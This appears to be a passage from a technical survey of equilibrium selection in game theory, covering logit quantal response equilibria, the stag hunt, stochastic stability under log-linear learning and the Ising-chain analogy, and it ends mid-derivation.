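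Several logit QRE can coexist at low temperature. To pick out one limit, McKelvey and Palfrey proposed following the QRE continuously from β = 0, where play is uniform. This path, called the principal branch, ends at a single Nash equilibrium for almost all games, meaning that the exceptions have probability zero when payoffs are drawn at random from a continuous distribution.

In a population with n strategies, n − 1 of the shares are free because all n sum to 1. Adding β makes n unknowns, and the logit conditions give n − 1 independent equations. In almost all games, the solutions therefore form smooth curves that never cross or fork.

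1. At β = 0 uniform play is the only solution, and for small β there is still only one, so a single curve starts there. It cannot return to β = 0 or close into a loop.
2. The curve cannot stop at a finite β. It also cannot run into a state where some strategy has share zero, because the logit rule gives every strategy a positive share. It must therefore continue to arbitrarily large β.
3. By the convergence theorem, the curve can then accumulate only at Nash equilibria. Almost all games have finitely many of these, and a continuous curve that kept travelling between two of them would also accumulate at points in between, so it converges to one.

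The branch may bend back, so that β falls for a stretch before rising again. The branch then contains several QRE at any β in that range. A researcher who raises β in small steps and re-solves the equations each time can lose the branch at such a bend and end up on a different curve.

Symmetric games need care because they are exceptional among two-player games. Zhang considers two players who earn 1 each if their choices differ and nothing if they match. Uniform play is a QRE at every β, but the path forks at β = 2 and can continue to the mixed equilibrium or to either of the two pure ones. In a single population, the path does not fork and stays at uniform play. Zhang proves that when both players must use the same probabilities, the path ends at one symmetric equilibrium in almost all symmetric games.

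In *A dynamic homotopy interpretation of the logistic quantal response equilibrium correspondence* (2005), Theodore Turocy turned the construction into a method for computing equilibria. The free software package Gambit uses it. The method measures progress by distance along the curve instead of by β, so it can follow the curve around bends. At each step, a predictor differentiates the logit equations to find the curve's direction and moves a short way along it. A corrector then uses Newton's method, which repeatedly solves a linear approximation, to return to the curve. If Newton's method converges quickly, the next step is longer, by up to 10% on the default setting. Older versions of Gambit stopped when β reached a million. Since version 16.2.0, Gambit has stopped when no player could gain more than a small fraction of the game's payoff range by switching strategies.

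Gambit's documentation traces the branch for a game that Selten published in 1975. Player 1 can stop at once, for payoffs of (1, 1), or continue, where player 1's payoff is listed first. Player 2 can then stop, for (0, 2), or hand the move back to player 1, who chooses between (2, 0) and (0, 3). Player 1 would choose (2, 0), so player 2 should stop if given the move. On the traced branch, player 1 stops at once with probability approaching 1, but player 2 plans to stop only half the time, even with β above a million. Because player 2 almost never gets to move, the plan has almost no effect on player 2's expected payoff, and the logit rule gives the two options about equal probability.

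McKelvey and Palfrey addressed this in *Quantal Response Equilibria for Extensive Form Games* (1998) by applying the noisy rule separately at each decision point. Player 2 then compares payoffs given that it is Player 2's turn, and stops with probability approaching 1 as the noise goes to zero. The zero-noise limit of a game with several moves can therefore depend on whether players make errors in choosing a whole plan or in choosing each move.

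### Risk dominance and the stag hunt

In a symmetric coordination game with two strategies, the principal branch ends at the risk-dominant equilibrium. Let x be the share of the first strategy and g(x) its payoff minus that of the second. Then g rises with x, from below zero at x = 0 to above zero at x = 1, and crosses zero at the mixed equilibrium. Suppose the second strategy is risk-dominant, meaning it is the better reply to uniform play, so g(1/2) is negative.

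1. For small β the share of the first strategy is about 1/2 + βg(1/2)/4, so the branch starts by moving below 1/2.
2. The branch can never get back to 1/2. At x = 1/2 the second strategy earns more, so at any β above zero the logit rule gives the first strategy less than half the weight, and x = 1/2 is not a QRE.
3. The branch must end at a Nash equilibrium with x no greater than 1/2. Since g(1/2) is negative and g is rising, the mixed equilibrium lies above 1/2. The only candidate left is x = 0, where everyone uses the second strategy.

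The stag hunt shows how this can leave players worse off. Two hunters each choose to hunt stag or hare. Hare earns 3 whatever the other hunter does, while stag earns 4 if both choose it and nothing otherwise. Everyone hunting stag is a strict Nash equilibrium and the best outcome in the game. But stag earns only 2 on average against a partner who is equally likely to choose either, so hare is risk-dominant.

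If s is the share hunting stag, the payoff gap between stag and hare is 4s − 3, and the average payoff is 4s² − 3s + 3. The logit condition can be solved for β in terms of s:

β = ln(s/(1 − s)) / (4s − 3).

On the principal branch s goes from 1/2 to 0.

| β | Share hunting stag | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 2.50 |
| 0.34 | 0.375 | 2.44 |
| 0.5 | 0.28 | 2.47 |
| 1 | 0.059 | 2.84 |
| 2 | 0.0025 | 2.99 |
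| infinite | 0 | 3.00 |

The average payoff falls slightly at first because hunters who give up on stag leave their stag-hunting partners with nothing, and this loss outweighs their own gain. Later, few stag hunters remain to lose out this way, and the average rises to 3.

The equilibrium with payoff 4 is also a limit of logit QRE, but not along this branch. A second curve appears at β ≈ 3.59, where about 92% of the population hunts stag, and splits into two arms as β grows. One arm approaches the equilibrium where everyone hunts stag, and the other approaches the mixed equilibrium at s = 3/4. At β = 5 there are three QRE, with average payoffs of about 3.00, 3.26 and 3.96. A population that starts from random play and cools gradually along the principal branch ends up hunting hare. A population that already hunts stag at β = 5 can keep doing so at the same temperature and with the same payoff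 matrix.

With more than two strategies, it is much harder to guess where the branch ends. Zhang gives this example, in which each row lists one strategy's payoffs against the three strategies in order:

| | Against 1 | Against 2 | Against 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Strategy 1** | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| **Strategy 2** | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| **Strategy 3** | 2 | 3 | 4 |

In Gambit's calculation, the branch ends at strategy 2, even though strategy 3 is the best reply to uniform play and strategy 1 is the natural counterpart of a risk-dominant strategy, since it is the best reply to any opponent who uses it at least half the time. Strategy 3 gains share first, which helps strategy 2 more than strategy 1. Once strategy 1 is rare, strategy 2 earns more than strategy 3.

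Strategies that nobody uses at zero temperature can also affect where the branch ends. Hilbe's example showed that duplicating an option can change the endpoint. Zhang's result is stronger. In any symmetric two-player game, adding a single suitable strictly dominated strategy can make the branch end at any chosen strict symmetric equilibrium. Take a coordination game in which strategy A earns 5 against A and 2 against B, while B earns 1 against A and 4 against B. The branch ends at A. Now add a strategy C that earns 0 against A, 2 against B and 6 against C. Against C, A earns 0 and B earns 7. C always earns less than B, so no Nash equilibrium uses it. But the noisy players near the start of the branch do use C, and B does so well against them that the branch now ends at B.

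The end of the branch depends on how the modeller lists options that rational players ignore, which counts against reading it as the rational choice among equilibria. This dependence may be less of a defect in a description of how people play. Zhang points to experiments by Cooper and colleagues in which strictly dominated strategies influenced which equilibrium players reached.

### When one player has more at stake

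If the two players have different payoffs, risk dominance needs a wider definition. John Harsanyi and Selten compared how much each player would lose by being the only one to leave an equilibrium. Of two pure equilibria, the one with the larger product of losses is risk-dominant. Turocy claimed in a 2005 paper that the principal branch leads to the risk-dominant equilibrium in two-by-two games in general. Zhang showed in the thesis that this is wrong once the game is asymmetric. Zhang and Hofbauer published the corrected analysis in *Quantal response methods for equilibrium selection in 2×2 coordination games* (2016).

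The following family of games shows how the claim fails. The row player earns 3 if both choose the first strategy and 1 if both choose the second. The column player earns k and 2k, respectively. Both earn nothing if their choices differ. The product of the two players' losses from deviating is 3k at the first equilibrium and 2k at the second, so the first is risk-dominant for every k. Changing k also leaves the Nash equilibria unchanged, because it only multiplies all of the column player's payoffs by a constant.

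But the principal branch depends on k. Let x and y be the probabilities with which the row and column players choose the first strategy. The row player's gain from choosing the first strategy over the second is 4y − 1, and the column player's is k(3x − 2). Against uniform play, the row player prefers the first strategy and the column player the second, so x rises and y falls as β increases from 0. The column player starts to prefer the first strategy if x reaches 2/3, and the row player starts to prefer the second if y falls to 1/4. With k = 1, x reaches 2/3 at β of about 0.69, and the branch ends at the first equilibrium. With k = 5, y reaches 1/4 at β of about 0.44, and the branch ends at the second.

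One can find the switching point by combining the two logit equations so that β cancels:

k(2 − 3x) ln(x/(1 − x)) = (4y − 1) ln((1 − y)/y).

As x goes from 1/2 to 2/3, the left side rises from zero to a peak of about 0.0841k and returns to zero. As y goes from 1/2 to 1/4, the right side rises from zero to a peak of about 0.2555 and returns to zero. The two sides must stay equal along the branch, so only the variable whose side has the lower peak moves past that peak. For k below about 3.04, x moves past its peak and the branch goes to the first equilibrium. For larger k, y moves past its peak instead.

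Larger payoffs act like a lower temperature, so the column player with k = 5 responds more sharply than the row player. The column player commits to the second strategy early, and the row player adapts. In Harsanyi and Selten's tracing procedure, players start from a common guess and gradually shift towards each other's actual behaviour. This procedure has no such effect and, according to Zhang, always leads to the risk-dominant equilibrium in these games.

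Zhang and Hofbauer obtain an especially simple rule for what they call the logarithmic game, in which players maximise expected payoff plus T times the sum of the logarithms of their choice probabilities, instead of T times entropy. When mismatches give both players zero, the branch ends at the equilibrium where the square roots of the two players' payoffs have the larger sum. In the family above, these sums are √3 + √k and 1 + √(2k), so the selected equilibrium switches at k of about 3.12, close to the logit value.

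Friedman and Mauersberger (2022), in *Quantal Response Equilibrium with Symmetry*, reach essentially the same conclusion without choosing a formula for the noise. They assume that both players follow the same response rule, which depends only on payoff differences and not on how the strategies are labeled. In two-strategy games, the player with the larger payoff gap between strategies must then favor the better one more strongly. Under certain conditions on the payoffs, the QRE that satisfy this requirement connect uniform play to exactly one Nash equilibrium, so the principal branch must end there under any noise that meets the assumptions.

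### Learning that stops at a finite temperature

McKelvey and Palfrey suggested that β rises as players gain experience and estimate payoffs more precisely. Play would then move along the principal branch towards a Nash equilibrium. Compte argues that in some games this process stops before play reaches the equilibrium, because players can estimate payoffs more precisely only while the behaviour of others is stable, and at higher β it may not be.

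In Compte's model, all players repeatedly apply the logit rule to one another's latest probabilities, with β fixed. If play settles, β rises slightly and the process repeats. Learning stops at the first β where play no longer returns to the QRE after a small disturbance. The standard test for this is to compute how a small change in the current probabilities changes the logit response, and check whether repeated application shrinks or magnifies the change.

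A two-strategy population game shows the effect. The first strategy earns 2 against the second, the second earns 1 against the first, and matching choices earn nothing. The first strategy's payoff advantage is 2 − 3x, where x is the share of the population playing it. Each β has one QRE, which moves from x = 1/2 to the Nash equilibrium at x = 2/3 as β rises from zero. A small rise in x makes the first strategy less attractive and lowers the response by 3βx(1 − x) times as much. When this factor exceeds 1, each round overshoots by more than the last. Learning therefore stops converging at β of about 1.37, where x is only 0.58. The average payoff there is 0.73, compared with 0.67 at the Nash equilibrium.

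Compte notes that the same thing happens in almost every game with no pure equilibrium. More surprisingly, it can happen in games with a single pure equilibrium. In one example the first three of four strategies beat one another in a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, earning 2 for a win and nothing otherwise. The fourth earns 1 against itself, 2 against the third and nothing against the other two. The first strategy earns the same as the fourth, except that against the fourth it earns θ, a number below 1. Everyone choosing the fourth strategy is a Nash equilibrium, but the result of learning depends on θ:

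| θ | Highest stable β reached | Share of strategy 4 there | β above which play is stable again |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.49 | no limit | 1 | – |
| 0.5 | 3.02 | 0.43 | 3.24 |
| 0.7 | 2.62 | 0.34 | 7.24 |
| 0.9 | 2.42 | 0.30 | 29 |

When θ is high, many noisy players use the first strategy, which makes the second attractive, then the third, then the fourth again. With θ = 0.9, the average payoff where learning stops is about 0.6, compared with 1 at the Nash equilibrium. The equilibrium would be stable for players who started with β above 29, but players whose precision rises gradually from zero never reach that value.

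The barrier can be wide in larger games too. Compte studies a centipede game in which two players each choose an exit date from 1 to 100. The prize is proportional to the earlier date, and whoever exits first takes 70% of it. Each player wants to exit just before the other, which pushes play towards the earliest dates. But learning stops at β = 0.3, where the most common exit date is 42. The best exit date keeps cycling between β = 0.3 and about 30, and settles at date 2 only above that range.

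None of this contradicts the convergence theorem, which describes the QRE as β grows but doesn't address whether players would reach them. The main weakness of Compte's argument is that the barrier depends on how players adjust, and Compte acknowledges that more gradual adjustment would raise it. In the two-strategy game above, everyone responds at once. If only a tenth of the population revised its choices each round, play would remain stable up to a β of about 28, where the QRE share is 0.659, close to the equilibrium value of 2/3.

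## Long-run play when noise is small but never absent

In a QRE, every player knows how the others choose. Another model follows a population whose players keep revising their strategies and occasionally make mistakes. Without mistakes, the population would stay at the first strict equilibrium it reached. Even very rare mistakes eventually move it from one equilibrium to another, and they determine how much time it spends at each. As the noise goes to zero, the population often spends nearly all its time at a single Nash equilibrium, which need not be the one at the end of the principal branch.

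### Log-linear learning and the Gibbs distribution

The best-known model of this kind is log-linear learning, which Lawrence Blume introduced in 1993. It is the revision process described earlier, in which one randomly drawn player at a time applies the logit rule to the others' current strategies. Because players respond only to current play, they don't need a theory of how others will behave.

The long-run distribution has a simple formula if the game has a potential function Φ. This is a function of all players' strategies that, when one player switches alone, changes by the same amount as that player's payoff. Every symmetric two-player game with two strategies has one. Suppose the first strategy earns a against itself and b against the second, and the second earns c against the first and d against itself. Subtracting c from the first column of the payoff matrix and b from the second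 leaves the payoff differences between strategies unchanged. The resulting matrix is symmetric, with a − c and d − b on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and its entries are the potential for a pair of players. If each player has several opponents, Φ is the sum of these potentials over all pairs that play each other (Miękisz, 2018, *Evolutionary game theory and population dynamics*).

In a potential game, the long-run probability of a profile s is proportional to exp(βΦ(s)), which is the Gibbs distribution. The proof uses a condition called detailed balance:

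1. Let s and s′ be two profiles that differ only in player i's strategy. With N players, the process moves from s to s′ with probability exp(βu_i(s′))/(N Z_i), where Z_i is the sum of exp(βu_i) over all of i's strategies. The others' strategies are the same in s and s′, so the reverse move has the same Z_i.
2. The probability of moving from s to s′, divided by the probability of moving back, is therefore exp(β(u_i(s′) − u_i(s))). By the definition of the potential, this equals exp(β(Φ(s′) − Φ(s))).
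3. If each profile has probability proportional to exp(βΦ), the flow of probability from s to s′ equals the flow from s′ to s. Since this holds for every pair of profiles, no profile gains or loses probability, and the distribution is stationary. The process has only one stationary distribution, so this is it.

The ratio of two profiles' probabilities is exp(β × their difference in potential). As β goes to infinity, all the probability goes to the profiles with the highest potential, which share it equally if there are several. Each of these is a Nash equilibrium, because any switch that benefited a single player would raise the potential, which is already at its maximum. A Nash equilibrium with a lower potential gets probability zero in the limit, even if it is strict.

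*Metastability of Asymptotically Well-Behaved Potential Games* points out that log-linear learning in a potential game is the same Markov chain as Glauber dynamics, a standard model of magnets, with energy equal to minus the potential. Physicists knew this process before economists did. The proof uses only the ratio between the probabilities of a move and its reverse, so it also covers other choice rules with the same ratio. Jaleel and Shamma (2018), in *Path to Stochastic Stability*, study one such rule, in which a player only has to compare the current strategy with one picked at random. The player always switches if the new strategy pays at least as much, and otherwise switches with probability exp(−β × the loss). The long-run distribution is again the Gibbs distribution, at every temperature.

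### Potential and payoff

In Osawa's coordination game, both players always receive the same payoff, so the potential is the payoff and the zero-noise limit is the best outcome for everyone. In general, the profile with the highest potential need not have the highest average payoff. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 3, 0, 5 and 1, mutual defection has potential 1 and mutual cooperation has potential −2, although each player receives 1 under mutual defection and 3 under mutual cooperation.

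The potential leaves out any effect that a player's choice has only on others. *Interplay of Elementary Interactions Causing Social Traps in Evolutionary Games* (2020) splits a payoff matrix into components and shows that a component depending only on the opponent's strategy doesn't affect logit play, because it adds the same amount to the payoff of each of a player's options. It can still change the average payoff by any amount.

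Selecting the profile with the highest potential can leave players with much lower payoffs than another equilibrium would, as the stag hunt with payoffs 4, 0 and 3 shows. Mutual stag has potential 4 − 3 = 1, mutual hare has potential 3 − 0 = 3, and the two mismatched profiles have potential 0. Suppose that each hunter also receives 100 whenever the partner hunts stag. Mutual stag then gives each hunter 104 and mutual hare still gives each 3, but the potential is unchanged and the population still ends up hunting hare. *Finite-time convergence to an $\epsilon$-efficient Nash equilibrium in potential games* (2024) calls the profiles with the highest potential "efficient" Nash equilibria. The name suits games in which the potential measures the common good, which it does not do here.

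### The stag hunt under repeated revision

In the original stag hunt with two hunters, the long-run probabilities are proportional to exp(β) for mutual stag, exp(3β) for mutual hare and 1 for each of the two mismatches. The average payoff per player is 4 for mutual stag, 3 for mutual hare and 1.5 for a mismatch.

| β | Both hunt stag | Both hunt hare | Mismatch | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
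| 0 | 25% | 25% | 50% | 2.50 |
| 0.5 | 20.3% | 55.1% | 24.6% | 2.83 |
| 1 | 11.0% | 81.0% | 8.1% | 2.99 |
| 1.5 | 4.6% | 93.3% | 2.1% | 3.02 |
| 3 | 0.2% | 99.7% | 0.02% | 3.00 |
| infinite | 0 | 100% | 0 | 3.00 |

The average payoff overshoots its limit. It is equal to

3 + (exp(β) − 3) / (exp(β) + exp(3β) + 2),

so it passes 3 at β = ln 3, or about 1.10, peaks at about 3.015 near β = 1.53, and then falls back towards 3. Compared with mutual hare, a mismatch costs the pair 1.5 per player and mutual stag gains them 1. Mismatches have the lowest potential, so they die out first as the temperature falls. For a while the hunters still meet at stag often enough to earn slightly more than 3 on average, but at lower temperatures these meetings become rare too.

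The overshoot is small here, but it means that a payoff above the equilibrium value at low temperature is not a sign of a calculation error. *Interplay of Elementary Interactions* reports larger effects of the same kind in square-lattice simulations, where the average payoff in some games peaks at an intermediate noise level.

On the principal branch of the same game, the average payoff first dips below 2.5 and never exceeds 3. In a QRE the two hunters choose independently, so when few hunt stag, those who do seldom meet each other. In log-linear learning each hunter responds to the other's current choice, so their choices become correlated and stag hunters meet more often.

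### Counting mistakes

The Gibbs formula requires a potential and a particular kind of noise. A more general method compares how hard it is to leave each equilibrium. It builds on the idea of stochastic stability, which Dean Foster and Peyton Young introduced in 1990. A state is stochastically stable if its long-run probability does not fall to zero as the noise vanishes.

Two 1993 papers applied this idea to games, one by Young and the other, *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, by Kandori, Mailath and Rob. Both assume uniform mistakes, meaning that a player fails to choose a best reply with the same small probability ε, however much the mistake lowers their payoff. The zero-noise limit is then the limit as ε goes to zero.

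Ten hunters each earn the average payoff from playing the stag hunt against the other nine. Stag is the best reply if at least seven of the other nine hunt stag. One hunter revises at a time.

- Starting from all hare, seven hunters must switch to stag by mistake. Each remaining hare hunter then faces seven stag hunters and switches without any further mistake.
- Starting from all stag, three hunters must switch to hare by mistake. Each remaining stag hunter then faces only six others and switches to hare.

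The probability of leaving all hare is therefore of order ε⁷, and that of leaving all stag is of order ε³. In the long run, all stag is (ε/(1 − ε))⁴ times as likely as all hare, which is about 1/6,600 at ε = 0.1. As ε goes to zero, all hare is the only stochastically stable state. Mailath and colleagues proved that the stochastically stable state in a two-strategy coordination game is the risk-dominant equilibrium, which takes more mistakes to leave than the other.

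Under the logit rule, a mistake is rarer the more it loses, so one adds up losses instead of counting mistakes. A mistake that loses c has probability roughly exp(−βc), and a best reply loses nothing. The seven mistakes that lead away from all hare lose 3, 2.56, 2.11 and so on down to 0.33, for a total of 11.67. The three that lead away from all stag lose 1, 0.56 and 0.11, for a total of 1.67. The totals differ by 10, which is also the difference in potential between the two states.

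Both methods must select the same equilibrium in a symmetric two-strategy coordination game with a large population. In the stag hunt, 3/4 of the population must err to leave the all-hare equilibrium, but only 1/4 must err to leave the all-stag equilibrium. The payoff gap shrinks linearly as the population approaches the mixed equilibrium, so the total payoff losses are areas of similar triangles, in the ratio (3/4)² to (1/4)². Hare's advantage is therefore 9 to 1 under the logit rule instead of 3 to 1, but both methods select hare because squaring two positive numbers preserves their order.

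With three or more equilibria, the population may move from one to another through a third, so comparing pairs is not enough. Miękisz sets out a general method that uses trees. A tree for equilibrium X has one arrow out of every other equilibrium, and all the arrows lead eventually to X. Each arrow has a resistance, which is higher when small noise is less likely to cause that move. The equilibrium that has the tree with the lowest total resistance is stochastically stable.

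In one of Miękisz's examples, players on a circle choose among A, B and C, interacting with their two neighbours under the logit rule. B risk-dominates A, C risk-dominates B, and A risk-dominates C, so risk dominance is cyclic. The path of least resistance from A to B has resistance 2, from B to C 4, and from C to A 2. The minimum-resistance trees rooted at A (B → C → A) and at C (A → B → C) each have total resistance 6, while the one rooted at B (C → A → B) has total resistance 4. The population therefore spends nearly all its time at B, which has the lowest payoff of the three.

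Whether the risk-dominant equilibrium is selected also depends on how players compare strategies. Miękisz reviews a model by Robson and Vega-Redondo in which each player meets only one partner per round, and the strategy with the higher average payoff in that round gains players. In the stag hunt, when everyone hunts hare, a few hunters who switch to stag by mistake may be paired with each other. They then earn 4 while everyone else earns 3, so stag spreads. The number of mistakes needed does not grow with the population. When everyone hunts stag, however, more than a fifth of the hunters must switch to hare by mistake for the stag hunters' average to fall below 3, even with the unluckiest pairing. All stag is therefore the stochastically stable state in a large enough population.

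### Mistakes that depend on the state

If ε stands for experimentation, it is odd to assume that players experiment equally often in every state. Bergin and Lipman (1996), in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, ask why players who all earn the game's highest payoff would experiment as much as players stuck at a worse equilibrium.

Suppose hunters err with probability ε when hare is the best reply, but with the smaller probability ε^α when stag is. Leaving all hare in the ten-player game still has a probability of order ε⁷, but leaving all stag now has a probability of order ε^(3α). If α exceeds 7/3, all stag becomes harder to leave and is selected in the limit. With ε = 0.1 and α = 3, all stag is about 200 times as likely as all hare. In Bergin and Lipman's example, the reversal needs only α > 3/2 in a large population, because the numbers of mistakes needed to leave the two equilibria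 are more nearly equal.

Their theorem is much more general, covering any finite process and almost any account of how mistakes move it. For any probability distribution that would persist in the process without mistakes, there are error rates, varying by state and all going to zero, that make the long-run distribution converge to it. Each strict Nash equilibrium is usually a resting point of the process without mistakes, so suitable error rates can select any of these equilibria or any mixture of them.

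With two resting points, the reason is simple. Suppose the error rates at the two points add up to a small fixed total. If players never err at the first point, the population gets stuck there, so that point has long-run probability 1. As the error rate rises at the first point and falls at the second, this probability moves continuously from 1 to 0 and takes every value in between. This holds however small the total is. For more than two resting points, Bergin and Lipman use a fixed-point theorem.

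The theorem has two limitations. First, vanishing mistakes can select only among outcomes that would persist without mistakes, so they cannot stabilise a state that players would leave by choosing best replies. Second, differences in error rates affect this selection only if the rates go to zero at different speeds. If players at one equilibrium always err ten times as often as players at another, the stochastically stable states are the same as with equal error rates, at least in the standard models, where the probability of each move is a polynomial in the error rate.

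Bergin and Lipman conclude that a modeller needs a theory of why mistakes happen. The logit rule is one such theory. Under it, error rates go to zero at different speeds because each depends on the payoff at stake. Van Damme and Weibull proposed another in 1998, in which players weigh the losses from mistakes against the effort of avoiding them (the control cost). Mistakes are then rarer at the risk-dominant equilibrium, so the model again selects that equilibrium. Kolstad, in *Evolution with endogenous mutations*, argues that this result arises because players consider payoff losses when they choose their error rates, and not because of the control costs. Players who experimented more when they were dissatisfied with their payoffs, as in Bergin and Lipman's example, could still reach the other equilibrium.

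### Several players revising at once

The order in which players revise can also affect the outcome. Blume shows in *The Statistical Mechanics of Best-Response Strategy Revision* that when players interact only with their neighbours and always choose best replies, revising in a random order is enough to make them coordinate on the risk-dominant strategy. Log-linear learning allows only one revision at a time. If several players can revise in the same period, each responds to strategies that the others may be abandoning, and the detailed balance argument no longer applies.

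Alós-Ferrer and Netzer (2010), in *The logit-response dynamics*, extended the tree method to any rule about who may revise and when. Each move is assigned a loss, which is the total payoff the revising players give up, given the others' current strategies. In the two-player stag hunt, the outcome is the same whether one hunter or both may revise. Leaving mutual hare takes a loss of 3 and leaving mutual stag takes a loss of 1, because one hunter's mistake is enough and the partner then follows.

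Congestion games are different because players want to avoid each other. In *The price of anarchy and stability in general noisy best-response dynamics*, Penna (2018) studies players who each put a job on one of several identical machines and want one with a low load. With three equal jobs and two machines, this is a version of the three-player minority game. Every split with two jobs on one machine and one on the other is a Nash equilibrium, and putting all three on one machine is not.

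If players revise one at a time, only the splits are stochastically stable. If any group of players may revise together, all eight profiles are. The process can get from any profile to any other without a single mistake:

1. At a split, each of the two players who share a machine is indifferent between staying and moving, as in the minority game. If both move at once, all three jobs end up on the same machine.
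2. The other machine is now empty, so moving there is a best reply for everyone. If only some players revise, the result is a split. If all three do, they crowd together again on the other machine.

How often this happens depends on how often players revise together. Suppose each player revises independently with probability p in every period. At zero temperature, the chance of going from a split to a crowded machine is p²/4, and the chance of going back is 3p(1 − p). With p = 1/2, the players crowd onto one machine in 1 period out of 13. They do so in just under 1% of periods with p = 0.1 and in 43% with p = 0.9. The zero-noise limit of this game therefore includes states that are not Nash equilibria, even though players choose only best replies.

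The loss can be greater with more machines. Penna measures an outcome by the ratio of its highest load to the lowest achievable one. With m machines, this ratio is at most 2 − 2/(m + 1) for Nash equilibria and at most 3/2 for the stochastically stable states of logit revision when players revise one at a time. When players can revise together, the ratio for stochastically stable states can come arbitrarily close to m. Penna also proves that in any game with a pure Nash equilibrium, at least one stochastically stable state is a Nash equilibrium.

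### Games without a potential

Many games have no potential. A symmetric game with three strategies has one only if going round the strategies in either direction gives the same total payoff:

a_12 + a_23 + a_31 = a_21 + a_32 + a_13.

In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the two sides of the condition for a potential are 3 and −3, so the game has no potential. Without one, the long-run distribution still exists and is unique, but probability can circulate among the profiles instead of balancing pair by pair. Finding the stochastically stable states then requires trees, and the answer can depend on the type of noise.

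Miękisz gives an example with n players on a circle and three strategies, A, B and C, whose payoffs depend on a number α between 0 and 0.5. Under uniform mistakes, C is stochastically stable for every such α. Under the logit rule, C is stable only if n is above 2 + 1/(0.5 − α), and B is stable if n is below it. With α = 0.4 the threshold is 12, so B is stable with 11 players and C with 13. The rules differ because leaving C requires many players to make a mistake that lowers each one's payoff by only 0.5 − α. Under the logit rule, such small mistakes are more likely than disastrous ones, whereas uniform counting gives both the same weight.

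Even a rescaled potential game can behave differently. In the family of coordination games introduced earlier, the row player earns 3 if both players choose the first strategy and 1 if both choose the second, while the column player earns k and 2k. The first equilibrium is risk-dominant for every k, but the game has an exact potential only at k = 4/3. For any other k, multiplying the column player's payoffs by a suitable constant gives a game with a potential, which is always highest at the first equilibrium.

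Under log-linear learning, one mistake is enough to leave either equilibrium, and the difficulty of leaving depends on the smaller of the two players' payoff losses from a mistake. That loss is min(3, k) at the first equilibrium and min(1, 2k) at the second. The process therefore selects the first equilibrium if k is above 1 and the second if k is below 1. When k is small, the column player has little at stake and often abandons the first equilibrium by mistake. This illustrates Alós-Ferrer and Netzer's general finding that logit revision can fail to select the potential's maximiser when the potential is not exact.

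In the same games, the principal branch leads to the first equilibrium when k is below about 3.04 and to the second when k is above it. Log-linear learning leads to the second equilibrium at k = 0.8 and to the first at k = 5. Both constructions use the logit rule and reach a Nash equilibrium at zero temperature, but they reach different equilibria at these two values of k.

Some games are only approximately potential games. *Dynamics in Near-Potential Games* (2011) shows that at any fixed temperature, the long-run distribution approaches the Gibbs distribution as the payoffs approach those of a potential game. The zero-noise limit is more sensitive to payoffs, because when players rarely err, a tiny payoff difference can decide which strategy they choose. The stochastically stable states come close to maximising the potential of the nearby game but may not maximise it exactly. If two equilibria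 have almost the same potential, a small error in measuring the payoffs can therefore change the predicted outcome.

### Players who like or dislike risk

So far every player has ranked strategies by expected payoff. Mohammadi, Gao and Zhang (2026), in *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games*, let players care about risk as well. A player values an uncertain payoff R at

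(1/γ) ln E[exp(γR)],

where E is the expected value over the possible opponents. For small γ this is about the mean of R plus γ/2 times its variance. A player with positive γ therefore likes risk, a player with negative γ dislikes it, and γ = 0 gives the expected payoff. Players then revise one at a time, with either uniform mistakes or logit noise in how they respond to these values.

In the stag hunt, hare is worth 3 at every γ because it carries no risk, while stag yields 4 or nothing and becomes more attractive as γ rises. Mohammadi and colleagues prove that in games like this one, each type of noise has a single cutoff for γ. A large population selects the equilibrium whose strategy has the better worst case, hare, when γ is below the cutoff, and the equilibrium with the higher payoff, stag, when γ is above it.

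With payoffs of 4, 0 and 3, the cutoff for γ is about 0.61 under uniform mistakes. At this γ, a hunter is indifferent between a certain 3 and a coin flip between 4 and 0, so stag and hare are equally good against a partner who is equally likely to choose either. Under the logit rule the cutoff is about 0.90, where a hunter values the same coin flip at 3.26. The coin flip's expected payoff is 2, so a hunter needs a strong taste for risk to reach either cutoff. Hunters who are neutral or averse to risk end up at hare.

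Risk attitudes make no difference if one equilibrium has both the higher payoff and the safer strategy. For example, suppose the first strategy earns 4 against itself and 1 against the second, while the second earns nothing against the first and 2 against itself. The first strategy then has the higher best-case and worst-case payoffs, and a large population selects it at every γ under both types of noise. Mohammadi and colleagues extend this result to games between two separate populations with different attitudes to risk. It is still not known which equilibrium logit noise selects in such games when payoff and safety favour different ones.

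## Games written as a chain of magnetic spins

Log-linear learning in a potential game is the same process as a standard model of a magnet, so results about magnets also apply to games. One group of physicists uses the simplest exactly solvable magnet, a chain of spins in which each spin interacts only with its two neighbours. In the thermodynamic limit of infinitely many players, a single formula gives the share of players using each strategy at every temperature.

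### The Ising chain and its solution

Lenz proposed the model in 1920 and Ernst Ising solved the one-dimensional case in 1925, as Mullick and Sen (2025) recount in *Sociophysics models inspired by the Ising model*. Each of N spins s_1, …, s_N is either +1 or −1. The last spin is a neighbour of the first, so the chain forms a ring. Its energy is

E = −J(s_1s_2 + s_2s_3 + … + s_Ns_1) − h(s_1 + s_2 + … + s_N).

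Neighbouring spins have lower energy when they are equal if the coupling J is positive, and when they are opposite if J is negative. A positive field h favours +1 for every spin. At inverse temperature β, each arrangement of spins has the Gibbs probability, proportional to exp(−βE), where E is the arrangement's energy.

To find the average spin one needs Z, the sum of exp(−βE) over all 2^N arrangements. The transfer matrix reduces this to a calculation with a two-by-two matrix. Benjamin and Dash (2019) set out the steps in *Thermodynamic susceptibility as a measure of cooperative behavior in social dilemmas*:

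1. Split each spin's field term equally between its two links. The weight exp(−βE) is then a product with one factor per link, exp(β(Jss′ + h(s + s′)/2)), where s and s′ are the spins at its ends.
2. Put the four possible values of this factor in a matrix V, whose first row is exp(β(J + h)), exp(−βJ) and whose second row is exp(−βJ), exp(β(J − h)). Multiplying V by itself sums over the spin that two links share. Going all the way round the ring therefore gives Z as the trace of V^N, the sum of its diagonal entries.
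3. The trace equals λ_+^N + λ_−^N, where λ_+ and λ_− are the eigenvalues of V:

   λ_± = exp(βJ) [cosh(βh) ± √(sinh²(βh) + exp(−4βJ))].

   As N grows, the larger eigenvalue λ_+ dominates, and (ln Z)/N tends to ln λ_+.
4. The field multiplies the total spin in the energy, so the derivative of ln Z with respect to h is β times the average total spin. Differentiating ln λ_+ and dividing by β gives the average spin:

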